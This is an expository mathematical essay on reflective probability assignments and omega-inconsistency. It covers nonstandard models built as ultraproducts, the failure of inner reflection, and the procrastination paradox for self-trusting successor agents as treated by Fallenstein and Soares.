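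The failure does not have to extend to arithmetic. Let the starting theory consist of all the true sentences of pure arithmetic. No computer program could list them, but the theory is consistent, and the fixed-point theorem requires no more than that. If F is now any property expressible without P, either some ordinary number has it or none does. In the first case both sides of the Gaifman condition are 1, and in the second case both are 0. An assignment can therefore satisfy the condition throughout pure arithmetic and violate it only for properties that involve P, as the one in H does. (A comparable theorem by Vann McGee concerns truth predicates, so the problem is not confined to probability.)

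The condition can also be stated as an axiom inside the language. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) includes it in one of two axiom systems for a probability symbol that applies to sentences containing that symbol. The axiom restricts P, whereas the argument above concerns ℙ, so the argument does not by itself refute the axiom. Under the axiom, P('H') is the limit of the values that P takes at the sentences "one of 0, ..., n has F". The reflection principle makes it certain that P('H') is above 0.99 and, for each ordinary n, certain that P's value at "one of 0, ..., n has F" is below 0.01. In a nonstandard model, however, n continues past all the ordinary numbers, and the values could rise there so that their limit still equals P('H').

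### Why the measure is still countably additive

An assignment with these values obeys the ordinary rules of probability, including countable additivity, even though F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on all have probability 0 and "some n has F" has probability 1. Countable additivity says that the probability of a union of countably many events that do not overlap is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that countably many events of probability 0 have a union of probability 0. Coherence requires ℙ to come from a measure μ over complete consistent theories, and μ is countably additive.

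The two facts are compatible because "some n has F" is not the union of the other events. In terms of μ, the event F(n) is the set of complete theories that contain the sentence F(n). The union of these events is the set of theories that contain at least one of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, and countable additivity correctly gives it probability 0. The event "some n has F" is the set of theories that contain the existence claim. This set is larger, since some complete consistent theories contain the existence claim along with the denial of every F(n). In a model of such a theory there is a witness, but no numeral names it. The theories of this kind have a total probability of 1:

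μ(some n has F) − μ(F(0) or F(1) or F(2) or ...) = 1 − 0 = 1.

A complete theory drawn at random according to μ is almost certainly omega-inconsistent itself. H and each of the countably many denials have probability 1, so with probability 1 the theory contains all of them.

The gap between the two events also arises for properties other than H. If the existence claim for some property corresponded exactly to the union of its instances, it would be inconsistent with the denials of all its instances taken together. By the compactness theorem, it would then be inconsistent with finitely many of those denials, so finitely many instances would cover the whole event. An existence claim therefore either implies that one of finitely many named numbers has the property, or can be true when no numeral names a witness.

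The same fact explains why coherence is enough to guarantee countable additivity. The elementary rules for coherent assignments involve only finitely many sentences at a time. A comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* addressed how to get from those rules to a countably additive measure. If infinitely many non-empty events are each described by a single sentence and do not overlap, no single sentence describes their union. For events that single sentences describe, countable additivity therefore requires nothing beyond finite additivity. Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends the measure to the remaining events.

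The terminology makes it easy to confuse the Gaifman condition with countable additivity. Campbell-Moore calls the condition N-additivity, where N stands for the natural numbers, and notes that Hannes Leitgeb had earlier called it σ-additivity, which is also the usual name for countable additivity. She explains that it combines countable additivity with the requirement that the domain consist of exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. Her thesis cites Gaifman and Snir's theorem that a coherent assignment satisfies the condition if and only if it comes from a countably additive measure over models whose numbers are the standard ones. An assignment that obeys the reflection principle therefore cannot come from such a measure, although it does come from a countably additive measure over complete theories.

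One can keep the standard numbers by giving up countable additivity instead. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* starts from the sentences that belong to every standard theory and takes a coherent assignment over them that obeys the reflection principle. It then defines a second, only finitely additive measure that is concentrated on standard theories and gives each sentence the same probability as before. Within the standard theories, "some n has F" is the union of F(0), F(1), F(2), ..., so this measure gives probability 1 to a union of countably many events that each have probability 0. It resembles a lottery with one ticket for every natural number, in which some ticket is certain to win but each has probability 0 of winning.

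The post attributes the weight on nonstandard theories to the requirement of countable additivity. This is a fair explanation, since all of that weight can move to standard theories if the requirement is dropped. But dropping it does not repair the assignment, because the Gaifman condition concerns only the probabilities of sentences, and the two measures agree on every sentence, including H and each F(n).

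## What do the models look like, and why is the intended one excluded?

A reflection axiom is a sentence of the form a < P('φ') < b, where a and b are rational numbers and ℙ(φ) lies between them. The reflection principle gives each of these axioms probability 1. There are only countably many choices of φ, a and b, so a complete theory drawn at random according to μ contains all the reflection axioms with probability 1.

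In any model of such a theory, the standard part of P('φ') is ℙ(φ) for every sentence φ of the language. The standard part exists because the axiom −1 < P('φ') < 2 keeps the value finite. A participant in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* suggested that the best way to picture the construction is as a collection of possible nonstandard models, each of which satisfies every sentence of probability 1. In this picture, one of the models is the true one, and rounding every value of its function P to the nearest real number gives ℙ.

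Inside such a model, P('φ') is ℙ(φ) plus an error that is zero or infinitesimal. (If ℙ(φ) is irrational and the model contains only fractions, we have to add ℙ(φ) and the error in a larger number system.) The errors differ from model to model. If the threshold sentence G has threshold 0.3 and ℙ(G) is 0.3, the error at G is negative in 30% of the models, weighted by μ, and zero or positive in the rest. Unless the starting axioms forbid it, even P('0 = 0') can be infinitesimally less than 1, and the rules of probability can fail by an infinitesimal. For example, P('φ') and P('φ and ψ') + P('φ and not ψ') have the same standard part, but the reflection principle does not make them equal.

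### Building a model in stages

We can construct a model with infinitesimal errors from interpretations that have no infinitesimal errors. Let G be equivalent to P('G') < 1, so that ℙ(G) = 1. For each i = 1, 2, 3, ..., let stage i be the interpretation with the ordinary natural and real numbers in which P('G') is 1 − 1/i and P('φ') is ℙ(φ) for every other sentence φ. G is true at every stage because 1 − 1/i is below 1.

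The numbers of the limit model are infinite sequences with one entry for each stage. The ordinary number 5 becomes the sequence 5, 5, 5, ..., and we add and multiply sequences entry by entry. *Hyperreals and Their Applications* (Wenmackers, 2012) shows that this is not yet a usable number system, using the sequences 0, 1, 1, 1, ... and 1, 0, 0, 0, .... Every entry of their product is 0 although neither sequence is 0 throughout, so division breaks down. To fix this, we count two sequences as the same number if they agree at a "large" set of stages. The second sequence then equals 0, since it differs from 0 at only one stage.

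For this to work, the large sets have to obey five rules:

- The set of all stages is large.
- Any set that includes a large set is large.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.
- For every set of stages, either it or its complement is large, and never both.
- No finite set is large.

A family of sets with these properties is called a free ultrafilter, and the limit model is an ultraproduct of the stages. The rules leave many choices open. For example, either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered stages form a large set, but the rules do not determine which. Wenmackers notes that proving a free ultrafilter exists depends on the axiom of choice, and the proof does not produce an example.

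By a theorem of Jerzy Łoś, a sentence is true in the limit model exactly when it is true at a large set of stages. The rules were chosen so that this holds. "φ and ψ" is true at the overlap of the stages where φ is true and those where ψ is true, and "not φ" is true at the complement of the stages where φ is true. For "some number has F", we pick a witness at each stage that has one, and the sequence of these witnesses is a witness in the limit model.

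Let δ be the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... Every term is positive, and for any ordinary positive integer k, all but finitely many terms are below 1/k, so δ is a positive infinitesimal. In the limit model, P('G') is 1 − δ.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 100 | Stage 1,000 | Limit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P('G') | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 − δ |
| P('G') < 1, and therefore G | true | true | true | true | true |
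| P('G') > 0.9 | false | false | true | true | true |
| P('G') > 0.99 | false | false | false | true | true |
| P('G') > 0.9999 | false | false | false | false | true |

The limit model satisfies every reflection axiom. For sentences other than G, P has the correct value at every stage. For G, the axioms require P('G') to exceed various fractions below 1. Each of these requirements holds from some stage onwards, but no stage satisfies all of them.

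The sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., which we call N, is a natural number of the limit model because every entry is a natural number. N is greater than every ordinary number, and δ is 1/N. H is the omega-inconsistency sentence from the previous section. If we also set P('H') to 1 − 1/i at stage i, then i is a witness for H at stage i, and N is a witness for H in the limit model.

Adjusting sentences one at a time will not produce a model of everything that has probability 1, but we can build one if we start from the base theory used in *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*. That theory consists of the sentences true in every interpretation that has the ordinary numbers and reads P as some function from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1. Let ℙ be an assignment that obeys the reflection principle and gives this theory probability 1, and list the sentences to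 which ℙ gives probability 1. The conjunction of the first i sentences also has probability 1. If it were true in no interpretation with ordinary numbers, its negation would belong to the base theory and also have probability 1, which is impossible. So some interpretation with ordinary numbers makes it true, and we can use that interpretation as stage i. Each sentence on the list is then true from some stage onwards, so the limit model satisfies them all.

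### Codes that stand for no sentence

The natural numbers of the limit model include codes of "sentences" that nobody could write down. For example, the codes of "G", "G and G", "G and G and G" and so on form a sequence, and this sequence is a number c of the limit model. It satisfies the arithmetical formula for "codes a sentence" because each of its entries does, but the sentence it codes would contain N copies of G. There is no reflection axiom for c, so the reflection principle does not restrict the value of P at c.

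This value can be very different from what the real sentences suggest. At stage i, let P give the sentence with j copies of G the value 1 − j/i if j is at most i, and 0 if j is greater. For one copy this is 1 − 1/i, as before. In the limit model, the sentence with j copies then has the value 1 − jδ for every ordinary j. These values are all infinitesimally close to 1, which is correct, since each sentence is logically equivalent to G. But the value at c is 1 − Nδ, which is 0, because N errors of size δ add up to 1. The reflection principle doesn't rule out this example, but the starting axioms could, by requiring P to give equivalent sentences equal values.

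No formula of the language can separate the real sentences from the others. At every stage, if some natural number has a property, then there is a least number that has it. By Łoś's theorem, the same holds in the limit model for every property the language can express, including properties that involve P. The language cannot express "greater than every ordinary number", because if N has this property then so does N − 1, so no least number has it. The language cannot express "the standard part of" either, because it could then express "n is greater than every ordinary number" as "the standard part of 1/n is 0". The rounding that turns P into ℙ can therefore be defined only from outside the model.

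### The limit as a process of estimation

The participant who described ℙ as the standard part of P offered what they called a "rather handwavy" account of how a nonstandard model could describe the real world. In this account, an agent computes an infinite sequence of approximations P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on to the assignment it is aiming for. Each stage i has a standard model of set theory in which P is interpreted as Pᵢ, and the true model is the ultraproduct of these models. The participant did not know whether anything would come of making the idea precise, and admitted that it still required a free ultrafilter "falling out of the sky".

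This reading makes the endpoint sentence much less strange. If the agent's estimates for G rise towards 1 without ever reaching it, then "my estimate for G is below 1" is true at every stage, even though the estimates converge to 1. Assigning G probability 1 is correct about the estimates, even if it is wrong about their limit.

It works less well for a threshold of 0.3. Suppose the estimates converge to 0.3 and fall below it at three stages out of every ten. G is then true at 30% of the stages, which is the right proportion. In the limit model, however, G is either true or false, depending on which of the ten groups of stages is large. That depends on the choice of ultrafilter, not on anything about the agent or its estimation process.

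The agent's estimates can also converge to ℙ without the limit model satisfying every sentence to which ℙ gives probability 1. Convergence ensures that the limit model satisfies the reflection axioms. But if the estimate for the endpoint sentence reached 1 and stayed there, the sentence would be false at all later stages and in the limit. To avoid this, the agent's estimates would have to approach certain values from a particular side without reaching them.

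A program can at least produce estimates that converge to an assignment obeying a form of the reflection principle. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat and the post's author, constructs such an assignment, though no computable test can determine when an estimate is close. Equivalently, an algorithm could compute the assignment's values if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. In this construction, a formula describing the algorithm replaces the symbol P.

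The algorithm first searches for a proof, in the starting theory, that its own outputs do not fit some finite list of claims about its behaviour. If it found such a proof, it would produce outputs that do fit the list, so a consistent starting theory contains no such proof. The algorithm then lists a complete theory that describes a coherent and reflective assignment. The theory's values may have infinitesimal parts, so the algorithm outputs their standard parts, a technique the post credits to Benja Fallenstein.

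Taking standard parts preserves the reflection principle because the principle uses strict inequalities. If the standard part of a value lies strictly between a and b, so does the value itself, and the theory then assigns probability 1 to the corresponding claim. This would fail for weak inequalities, because the standard part of 0.7 + δ is at most 0.7 but 0.7 + δ itself is not.

### The intended interpretation

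In the intended interpretation, the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P stands for ℙ. This interpretation satisfies the starting theory if that theory is true of the ordinary numbers. It also satisfies every reflection axiom, since a < P('φ') < b is an axiom only if ℙ(φ) lies between a and b. But the endpoint sentence G is false in it, because ℙ(G) is exactly 1. Almost every theory drawn according to μ contains G, so the intended interpretation has probability 0.

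The reflection axioms are not responsible for this. If the starting theory is PA, the limit model with P('G') = 1 − δ and the intended interpretation both satisfy PA and all the reflection axioms, but G is true in the first and false in the second. PA and the reflection axioms therefore neither prove nor refute G. They have a model with the ordinary numbers, whereas the probability-one theory, which also contains H, has none.

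The proof that ℙ exists even uses the intended interpretation. The fixed-point argument requires that, for any candidate assignment, some coherent assignment gives probability 1 to the candidate's reflection axioms. One such assignment gives 1 to every sentence that is true when we read P as the candidate over the ordinary numbers, and 0 to the rest. If the candidate is ℙ itself, this assignment describes ℙ correctly but differs from it, because it gives 0 to the endpoint sentence, to which ℙ gives 1.

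The same idea answered an objection from 2013. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noticed that the draft's theorem allowed only starting theories without P, so the axiom schemas of set theory would not apply to formulas containing P. The commenter suggested admitting any theory that is consistent with the reflection axioms of every coherent candidate. This can be checked for set theory by interpreting P as the candidate in a standard model. One of the paper's authors agreed that the suggestion looked as if it would work. For PA, it means that the induction axioms can cover formulas containing P, because induction over the ordinary numbers holds for every property, but these axioms do not remove the nonstandard numbers.

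Many theories have unintended models. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, calls the standard model of the natural numbers the best candidate for an intended interpretation that no deductive system can capture. He also argues that nonstandard models don't support doubts about our conception of the standard numbers. PA fails to capture the standard numbers because it has other models as well, whereas the probability-one theory doesn't have the standard numbers as a model at all. If Gaifman is right that we have a definite conception of the standard numbers, we cannot defend the probability-one theory by saying that its models are just as good an account of what we meant by "number".

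### Every complete theory has probability 0

ℙ gives every complete theory probability 0, so a probability of 0 is not remarkable in itself. In 2013, a commenter called tickli suggested that the construction produces only nonstandard models. One of the paper's authors then asked whether any single model could have positive probability, and guessed that none could. tickli replied with a proof outline, which uses a sentence that splits any sentence of positive probability in two.

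Let A be a sentence with ℙ(A) > 0, and choose a fraction p between ℙ(A)/3 and 2ℙ(A)/3. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that is provably equivalent to

A and P('A and S') < p.

Write x for ℙ(A and S). If x were below p, the reflection principle would give probability 1 to P('A and S') < p. S would then have the same probability as A, so x would equal ℙ(A), which is above p. If x were above p, the principle would give P('A and S') < p probability 0. S would then have probability 0, and so x would be 0, which is below p. Both cases are contradictory, so

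ℙ(A and S) = p and ℙ(A and not S) = ℙ(A) − p.

Each part has less than two thirds of the probability of A.

If a complete theory had a positive probability q, every sentence in it would have a probability of at least q. We split "0 = 0", which has probability 1, with p = 1/2. The theory contains one of the two halves. We then split that half with p = 1/4, and so on. After 20 steps the theory contains a sentence with a probability below one in a million, and after enough steps it contains one with a probability below q, so q cannot be positive.

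So no mixture of countably many complete theories obeys the reflection principle. The measure μ must be spread over uncountably many theories, as a uniform distribution is spread over a line segment. Almost all of these theories agree on the standard part of P at every sentence. They differ on comparisons such as P('A and S') < p, which depend on the infinitesimal errors.

The intended interpretation is nevertheless excluded more strongly than a typical point on a line, which has probability 0 but lies in intervals of positive length, however short. At each step of the halving, the intended interpretation belongs to the half "A and not S", because ℙ(A and S) is exactly p, not below p. After k steps it still belongs to a set of theories with probability 1/2ᵏ, so no finite number of these steps excludes it. But the endpoint sentence is true in the intended interpretation and has probability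 0, so its negation has probability 1 and excludes the intended interpretation.

### Keeping arithmetic correct

If we start from all the true sentences of pure arithmetic, the probability-one theory is arithmetically sound, meaning that it proves no false sentence of pure arithmetic. It is still omega-inconsistent, but only in sentences that contain P.

The models of this theory contain nonstandard numbers but satisfy the same sentences without P as the standard model. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, their nonstandard even numbers are also sums of two primes. None of their numbers codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA, whereas some number does in every model of PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Every splitting sentence must involve P, because a sentence of pure arithmetic now has probability 0 or 1.

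An assignment started from true arithmetic also gives PA probability 1, so an assignment can start from PA and be arithmetically sound, but the reflection principle does not guarantee soundness. The existence theorem applies to any consistent theory, including PA plus "PA is inconsistent". If we start from that theory, ℙ gives probability 1 to an arithmetical falsehood, and the intended interpretation does not satisfy even the starting theory. One of the paper's authors remarked in the 2013 discussion that the claim that the axioms are inconsistent has positive probability "in our formalism". That is true of some assignments that give PA probability 1, but an assignment started from true arithmetic gives the claim probability 0.

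If ℙ is limit-computable, meaning that its values are limits of computable guesses, it must give some arithmetical truth a probability below 1. A formula of arithmetic can define such a ℙ, but by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define an assignment that gives 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. Such a ℙ can still be arithmetically sound as long as it gives every truth a positive probability, because then no falsehood has probability 1.

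## Can a reasoner with such an assignment trust itself and its successors?

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but an assignment that obeys the reflection principle can rule out a high probability for "0 = 1". It gives "0 = 1" probability 0, so by the principle it gives probability 1 to the statement that its own probability for "0 = 1" is below one in a million, or below any other positive rational number. This is some progress on the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, which implies that PA proves "if PA proves Q, then Q" only when it also proves Q.

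The probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem is false, because ℙ can assign probability 1 to "if P('Q') ≥ 0.9, then Q" without assigning probability 1 to Q. For example, let Q be "0 = 1", which has probability 0. By the reflection principle, ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P('Q') < 0.9", so the if-then statement also gets probability 1. The same argument works for any positive threshold.

When we replace provability with probability, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step that requires "if P('L') is at least 0.9, then it is certain that P('L') is at least 0.9", where L is a specially built sentence. The reflection principle supports only versions with some slack, such as "then it is almost certain that P('L') is at least 0.8999", and the slack can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

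So a reasoner with this assignment can trust itself about particular sentences. But an agent deciding whether to hand over to a successor needs a general rule, because it can't list in advance every sentence the successor will consider.

### The general rule has probability 0

Inner reflection is the general rule written in the language: for every sentence φ and all rational a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1. Let C be the claim that P is coherent and gives probability 1 to every axiom of PA. Let G again be equivalent to P('G') < 1, so ℙ(G) = 1.

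Suppose that inner reflection, C and P('G') < 1 all hold together. A contradiction follows in three steps.

1. By C, P('G') is not negative, so −1 < P('G') < 1.
2. Inner reflection, with a = −1 and b = 1, then gives P('−1 < P('G') < 1') = 1.
3. The sentence inside the quotation marks implies G, given the axioms of PA. By C, P gives a consequence at least as much as its premise, so P('G') = 1.

Inner reflection and C therefore imply that P('G') is not below 1, which means G is false. But ℙ(G) = 1, so ℙ assigns probability 0 to the conjunction of inner reflection and C.

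If P names ℙ, inner reflection is the statement that ℙ obeys the reflection principle, which it does. ℙ is also coherent and gives PA probability 1. It has both properties, yet it assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does not have both. This results from the instance of inner reflection for G in step 2. In the intended interpretation, that instance is trivially true because ℙ(G) is exactly 1, which makes its "if" clause false. But ℙ assigns that clause probability 1.

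We can consistently add the coherence statement C to the starting axioms, just as we can add induction for formulas containing P, because every candidate in the fixed-point proof is coherent. ℙ then assigns probability 1 to C and probability 0 to inner reflection, as Christiano remarked in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. If the axioms do not include C, the argument leaves open whether inner reflection could hold in a model where P assigns two equivalent sentences values that differ by an infinitesimal.

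"Inner reflection and C" has probability 0, so one cannot condition on it. If its probability were positive, even if small, one could do so, and perhaps repeat the process to get an assignment containing more and more information about its own reliability.

### Inner reflection without the reflection principle

A different assignment, ℙ*, gives probability 1 to both inner reflection and C but violates the original principle. ℙ* is the assignment from the fixed-point proof that describes ℙ correctly but is distinct from it. The description is correct because ℙ* gives probability 1 to exactly the sentences that are true in the intended interpretation, which include inner reflection and C.

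ℙ* is badly wrong about itself, though, as its values for G show.

| | ℙ | ℙ* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of G | 1 | 0 |
| What is certain about P('G') | It is within any positive rational distance of 1, but below 1 | It is exactly 1 |
| Error about the assignment's own value for G | Infinitesimal | 1 |
| Probability of "inner reflection and C" | 0 | 1 |

A different choice of ℙ* would not avoid the error, because any coherent assignment that is certain of inner reflection and C must be certain that P('G') = 1, and so must give G probability 0.

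### Allowing a fixed margin

Since the trouble comes from an exact comparison, we might weaken the rule. Choose a margin ε, say 0.01, and require only that if a < P('φ') < b, then

P('a − 0.01 < P('φ') < b + 0.01') > 0.99.

For each particular φ, a and b, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that if P('φ') lies between a and b, then P gives more than 0.99 to the wider claim, which says that P('φ') lies in an interval extending past both a and b. Suppose instead that ℙ assigns positive probability to P('φ') lying between a and b while P gives the wider claim at most 0.99. Then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, by the contrapositive of the reflection principle. This puts ℙ(φ) strictly inside the wider interval, so by the reflection principle ℙ assigns the wider claim probability 1. Applying the principle to the wider claim shows that ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P giving that claim more than 0.99, which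 contradicts the supposition.

An agent can therefore be certain of the weakened rule for each sentence it can write down. This doesn't imply that it is certain of the rule for all sentences at once, because a nonstandard model also contains codes that don't correspond to any actual sentence, and the rule may fail for those codes.

It is harder to say whether some ℙ can be certain of the general rule with a fixed margin. The fixed-point proof does not help, because it measures closeness on finitely many sentences at a time, and a fixed margin has to cover infinitely many at once. A possible refutation for small ε would use this difference. It would build an infinite family of liar-like sentences from a Lipschitz function (one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input) that moves every point by more than some fixed distance. This is only a proof sketch, and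 it may rule out a slightly stronger rule rather than this one.

A reasoner can also come to trust its later self gradually. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

### Putting off a task for ever

Too much trust in successors causes a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be achieved either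 way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox.

MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a note on the paradox among the results of a workshop held that December. In the note, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series T₀, T₁, T₂, ... extends PA and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that whatever the next theory proves is true, then all the theories have only nonstandard models.

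The button leads to a proof, if we assume that a program can list the axioms of all these theories in order. Let agent n use the theory Tₙ, and let it press the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it. The definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma allows it. Now reason inside Tₙ about agent n+1:

1. Agent n+1 either presses the button or refrains because Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n+1 presses it.
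2. In the second case an agent after n+1 really does press it, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound.
3. In both cases some agent after n presses the button.

So Tₙ proves that some agent after n presses the button. This is true for every n, so under the rule every agent waits. Each theory also proves this for any particular agent, because PA can check the finite proof that led that agent to wait. Tₙ therefore proves that some agent after n presses the button, but also that agent n+1 does not, that agent n+2 does not, and so on, which makes it omega-inconsistent. In any model of Tₙ, the agent that presses the button has a nonstandard number.

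The theorem depends on soundness. Another report in MIRI's list, also by Fallenstein, describes an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves only that the next is *consistent*. Sound theories are true of the standard numbers, so this weaker trust does not force nonstandard models. But it gives an agent little assurance, because a consistent theory can still prove, as T₀ does, that somebody will press a button that nobody presses.

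The result is worse if all the agents share a single theory that proves its own soundness, because such a theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If they all use an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, step 2 fails because ZFC cannot prove its own soundness. An agent that waits only when it has a proof then presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must be careful not to bring the paradox back.

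### Procrastination with probabilities

Fallenstein and Soares report that the 2013 probabilistic construction is subject to the procrastination paradox "in almost the same form" as systems based on proofs, and cite Fallenstein's 2014 note, *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*. The paradox follows from the reflection principle in a few lines.

Number the agents 1, 2, 3, ... and let them all use the same assignment ℙ. They become harder to satisfy as time passes. Agent 1 waits if the probability that a later agent presses the button is at least 0.9, agent 2 requires 0.99, agent 3 requires 0.999, and so on. Write tₙ for the threshold of agent n, and L(n) for "some agent after n presses the button". The diagonal lemma lets us define the agents so that

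agent n presses the button if and only if P('L(n)') < tₙ.

Suppose that ℙ(L(n)) is below tₙ for some n. If an agent after n+1 presses the button, then an agent after n does, so ℙ(L(n+1)) is no greater than ℙ(L(n)). It is therefore below the higher threshold tₙ₊₁. By the reflection principle, it is certain that P('L(n+1)') is below tₙ₊₁, and so that agent n+1 presses the button. L(n) then has probability 1, which contradicts the supposition.

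So ℙ(L(n)) is at least tₙ for every n. Since these probabilities never increase with n, each is at least as large as every later threshold, and so must be 1. Because 1 is strictly above tₙ, the reflection principle makes it certain that P('L(n)') is above tₙ, and therefore that agent n waits.

ℙ now assigns probability 1 to somebody pressing the button and probability 0 to each agent 1, 2, 3, ... pressing it. L(1) has the same role here as the sentence H that showed the assignment to be omega-inconsistent, except that the agents act on it. Every agent waits, because it consults ℙ and finds that a later press has probability 1, which meets its requirement.

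The agents do not have to distinguish 1 from 1 minus an infinitesimal, because agent 1 compares a probability of 1 with a threshold of 0.9, and agent 2 compares it with 0.99. Someone who dismisses the endpoint sentence as a harmless rounding error cannot dismiss this case in the same way, because the goal fails completely even though the agents' beliefs about ℙ are accurate to every decimal place.

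The thresholds do not have to rise. If every agent requires a probability of 0.9, the first half of the argument shows that ℙ(L(n)) is at least 0.9 for every n, so every agent waits.

### The same problem with an oracle

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose each agent is a program that must press the button if the probability of a later press is below 1, and may do anything if that probability is exactly 1.

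Let bᵢ be the probability that a second program outputs "yes". This program outputs "yes" if agent i presses the button, and otherwise gives the answer of the corresponding program for agent i+1. We read bᵢ as the probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button.

If bᵢ were below 1, bᵢ₊₁ would be too, since a "yes" from the later program leads to a "yes" from the earlier one. Agent i would then have to press the button. That would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction, so every bᵢ is 1. The rule then places no restriction on what the agents do, and it is consistent that none of them ever presses the button.

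This version needs no nonstandard numbers. Checking agent 1 requires checking agent 2, then agent 3, and so on, so if nobody presses the button, an ordinary program would run forever without settling the answer. The oracle must still give a probability, but each bᵢ only has to agree with the next one and with what agent i does, so they can all be 1. In the version with ℙ, by contrast, "some later agent presses the button" is a single existential sentence, and a model can make it true by including an agent with a nonstandard number who presses it.

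### Finite agents and infinite delays

One could reply that a real agent will never face this problem. If there are only finitely many steps, the last agent knows it has no successor, so it presses the button. The same is true if each agent must choose a successor with a lower number in a countdown from some finite value. A single agent without an infinite line of successors also cannot pass the task along forever.

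Many other decision methods also fail on choices with an infinite horizon. Suppose that pressing at step n gives a utility of 1 − 1/(n+1) and never pressing gives 0. Pressing one step later is always better, so even an agent that knows everything has no best plan. On this view, it's unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite problems.

That is a good reply to the example with rising payoffs but not to the button problem. People see at once that the solution there is to press now, even when they imagine infinitely many steps. A formal theory that misses this solution fails to capture how we reason about such cases, which gives some reason to doubt the theory elsewhere. The informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and, as Fallenstein and Soares stress, no particular kind of logic. We can easily design agents that press the button, but the simplest ones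 do so because they lack the trust that the construction was supposed to provide.

The countdown also limits how many times an agent can rewrite itself. Fallenstein and Soares consider a series that starts with ZFC as T₀, where each further theory adds the claim that the one before it is sound. An agent that begins with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the series reaches T₀, and this kind of argument can't justify another rewrite. An agent that expects to improve itself many times would have to decide the number at the start.

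They find it more promising to restrict what the agents trust each other about. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about claims of the form "for every number m, such-and-such holds of m", where a program can check each case. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" can be such a claim, because if it is false, somebody could find that out at a definite moment. "Some later agent presses the button" is not, because no moment would show it to be false. The agents therefore lack the trust that the paradox requires, but the sequence still allows an unlimited number of rewrites.

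This restricted trust can cover many more goals if rewards are discounted, so that later rewards count for less and the weights have a finite sum. An agent can then compare two plans by looking at the first m steps and adding the most that all the remaining steps could contribute. One plan is at least as good as another if no such comparison rules this out, so "this plan is at least as good" becomes a claim about every m. Under suitable assumptions about computability, the agent can then trust its successor's proofs about which plan is better.

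The relevant property is continuity, which here means that events sufficiently late can change the total utility only slightly. The button goal is as discontinuous as possible, because pressing the button is worth 1 no matter how late it happens, while never pressing it is worth 0. Multiplying the reward by 0.9 at each step removes this jump, because the value of pressing at step n then approaches 0, the value of never pressing, as n grows.

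Continuity also limits the harm that omega-inconsistency can do. Suppose an agent is considering waiting, and ℙ assigns probability 1 to somebody pressing the button at some step but probability 0 to a press at each ordinary step. With the original goal, waiting looks as good as pressing. With the discounted goal, a press at a nonstandard step N is worth 0.9^N, which is infinitesimal, so it adds nothing to the value of waiting. Pressing now is worth 1, so the agent presses.

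The remedy requires a continuous utility function, which not everyone will want. As t grows, such a function must bring the value of a flourishing civilisation that ends after t steps towards the value of one that lasts forever. Anyone who thinks permanence is better than any finite span by some fixed amount has a discontinuous utility function, so the remedy does not apply to them.

### Actions that the agent is certain not to take

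Continuity does not help with the other difficulty with decisions, which arises in a single choice between two actions. In the example from *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, G is the threshold sentence for 0.1, action B yields 5, and action A yields 10 unless G is true.

If the agent is certain not to take A, the probability of G given A can be a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle does not restrict. Suppose, for example, that P gives "the agent takes A" the infinitesimal value δ:

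| | Value of P | Standard part |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes A | δ | 0 |
| G, and the agent takes A | 0.6δ | 0 |
| G, given that the agent takes A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The agent takes B | 1 − δ | 1 |
| G, and the agent takes B | about 0.1 | 0.1 |
| G, given that the agent takes B | about 0.1 | 0.1 |

Given A, the agent assigns probability 0.4 to G being false, so it values A at 4 and takes B. If P names ℙ, then G is false and A would have paid 10. Nothing in the agent's experience will correct its estimate.

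There seems to be a second assignment in which the same agent does well. Let ℙ give "the agent takes A" probability 1. The reflection principle now keeps P('G and the agent takes A') close to 0.1 and P('the agent takes A') close to 1, so their ratio is close to 0.1 and the agent values A at about 9. It therefore takes A, in agreement with the probability ℙ assigned. The axioms and the decision rule are the same in both cases. The existence theorem provides an assignment that obeys the reflection principle but does not determine which of the two the agent gets.

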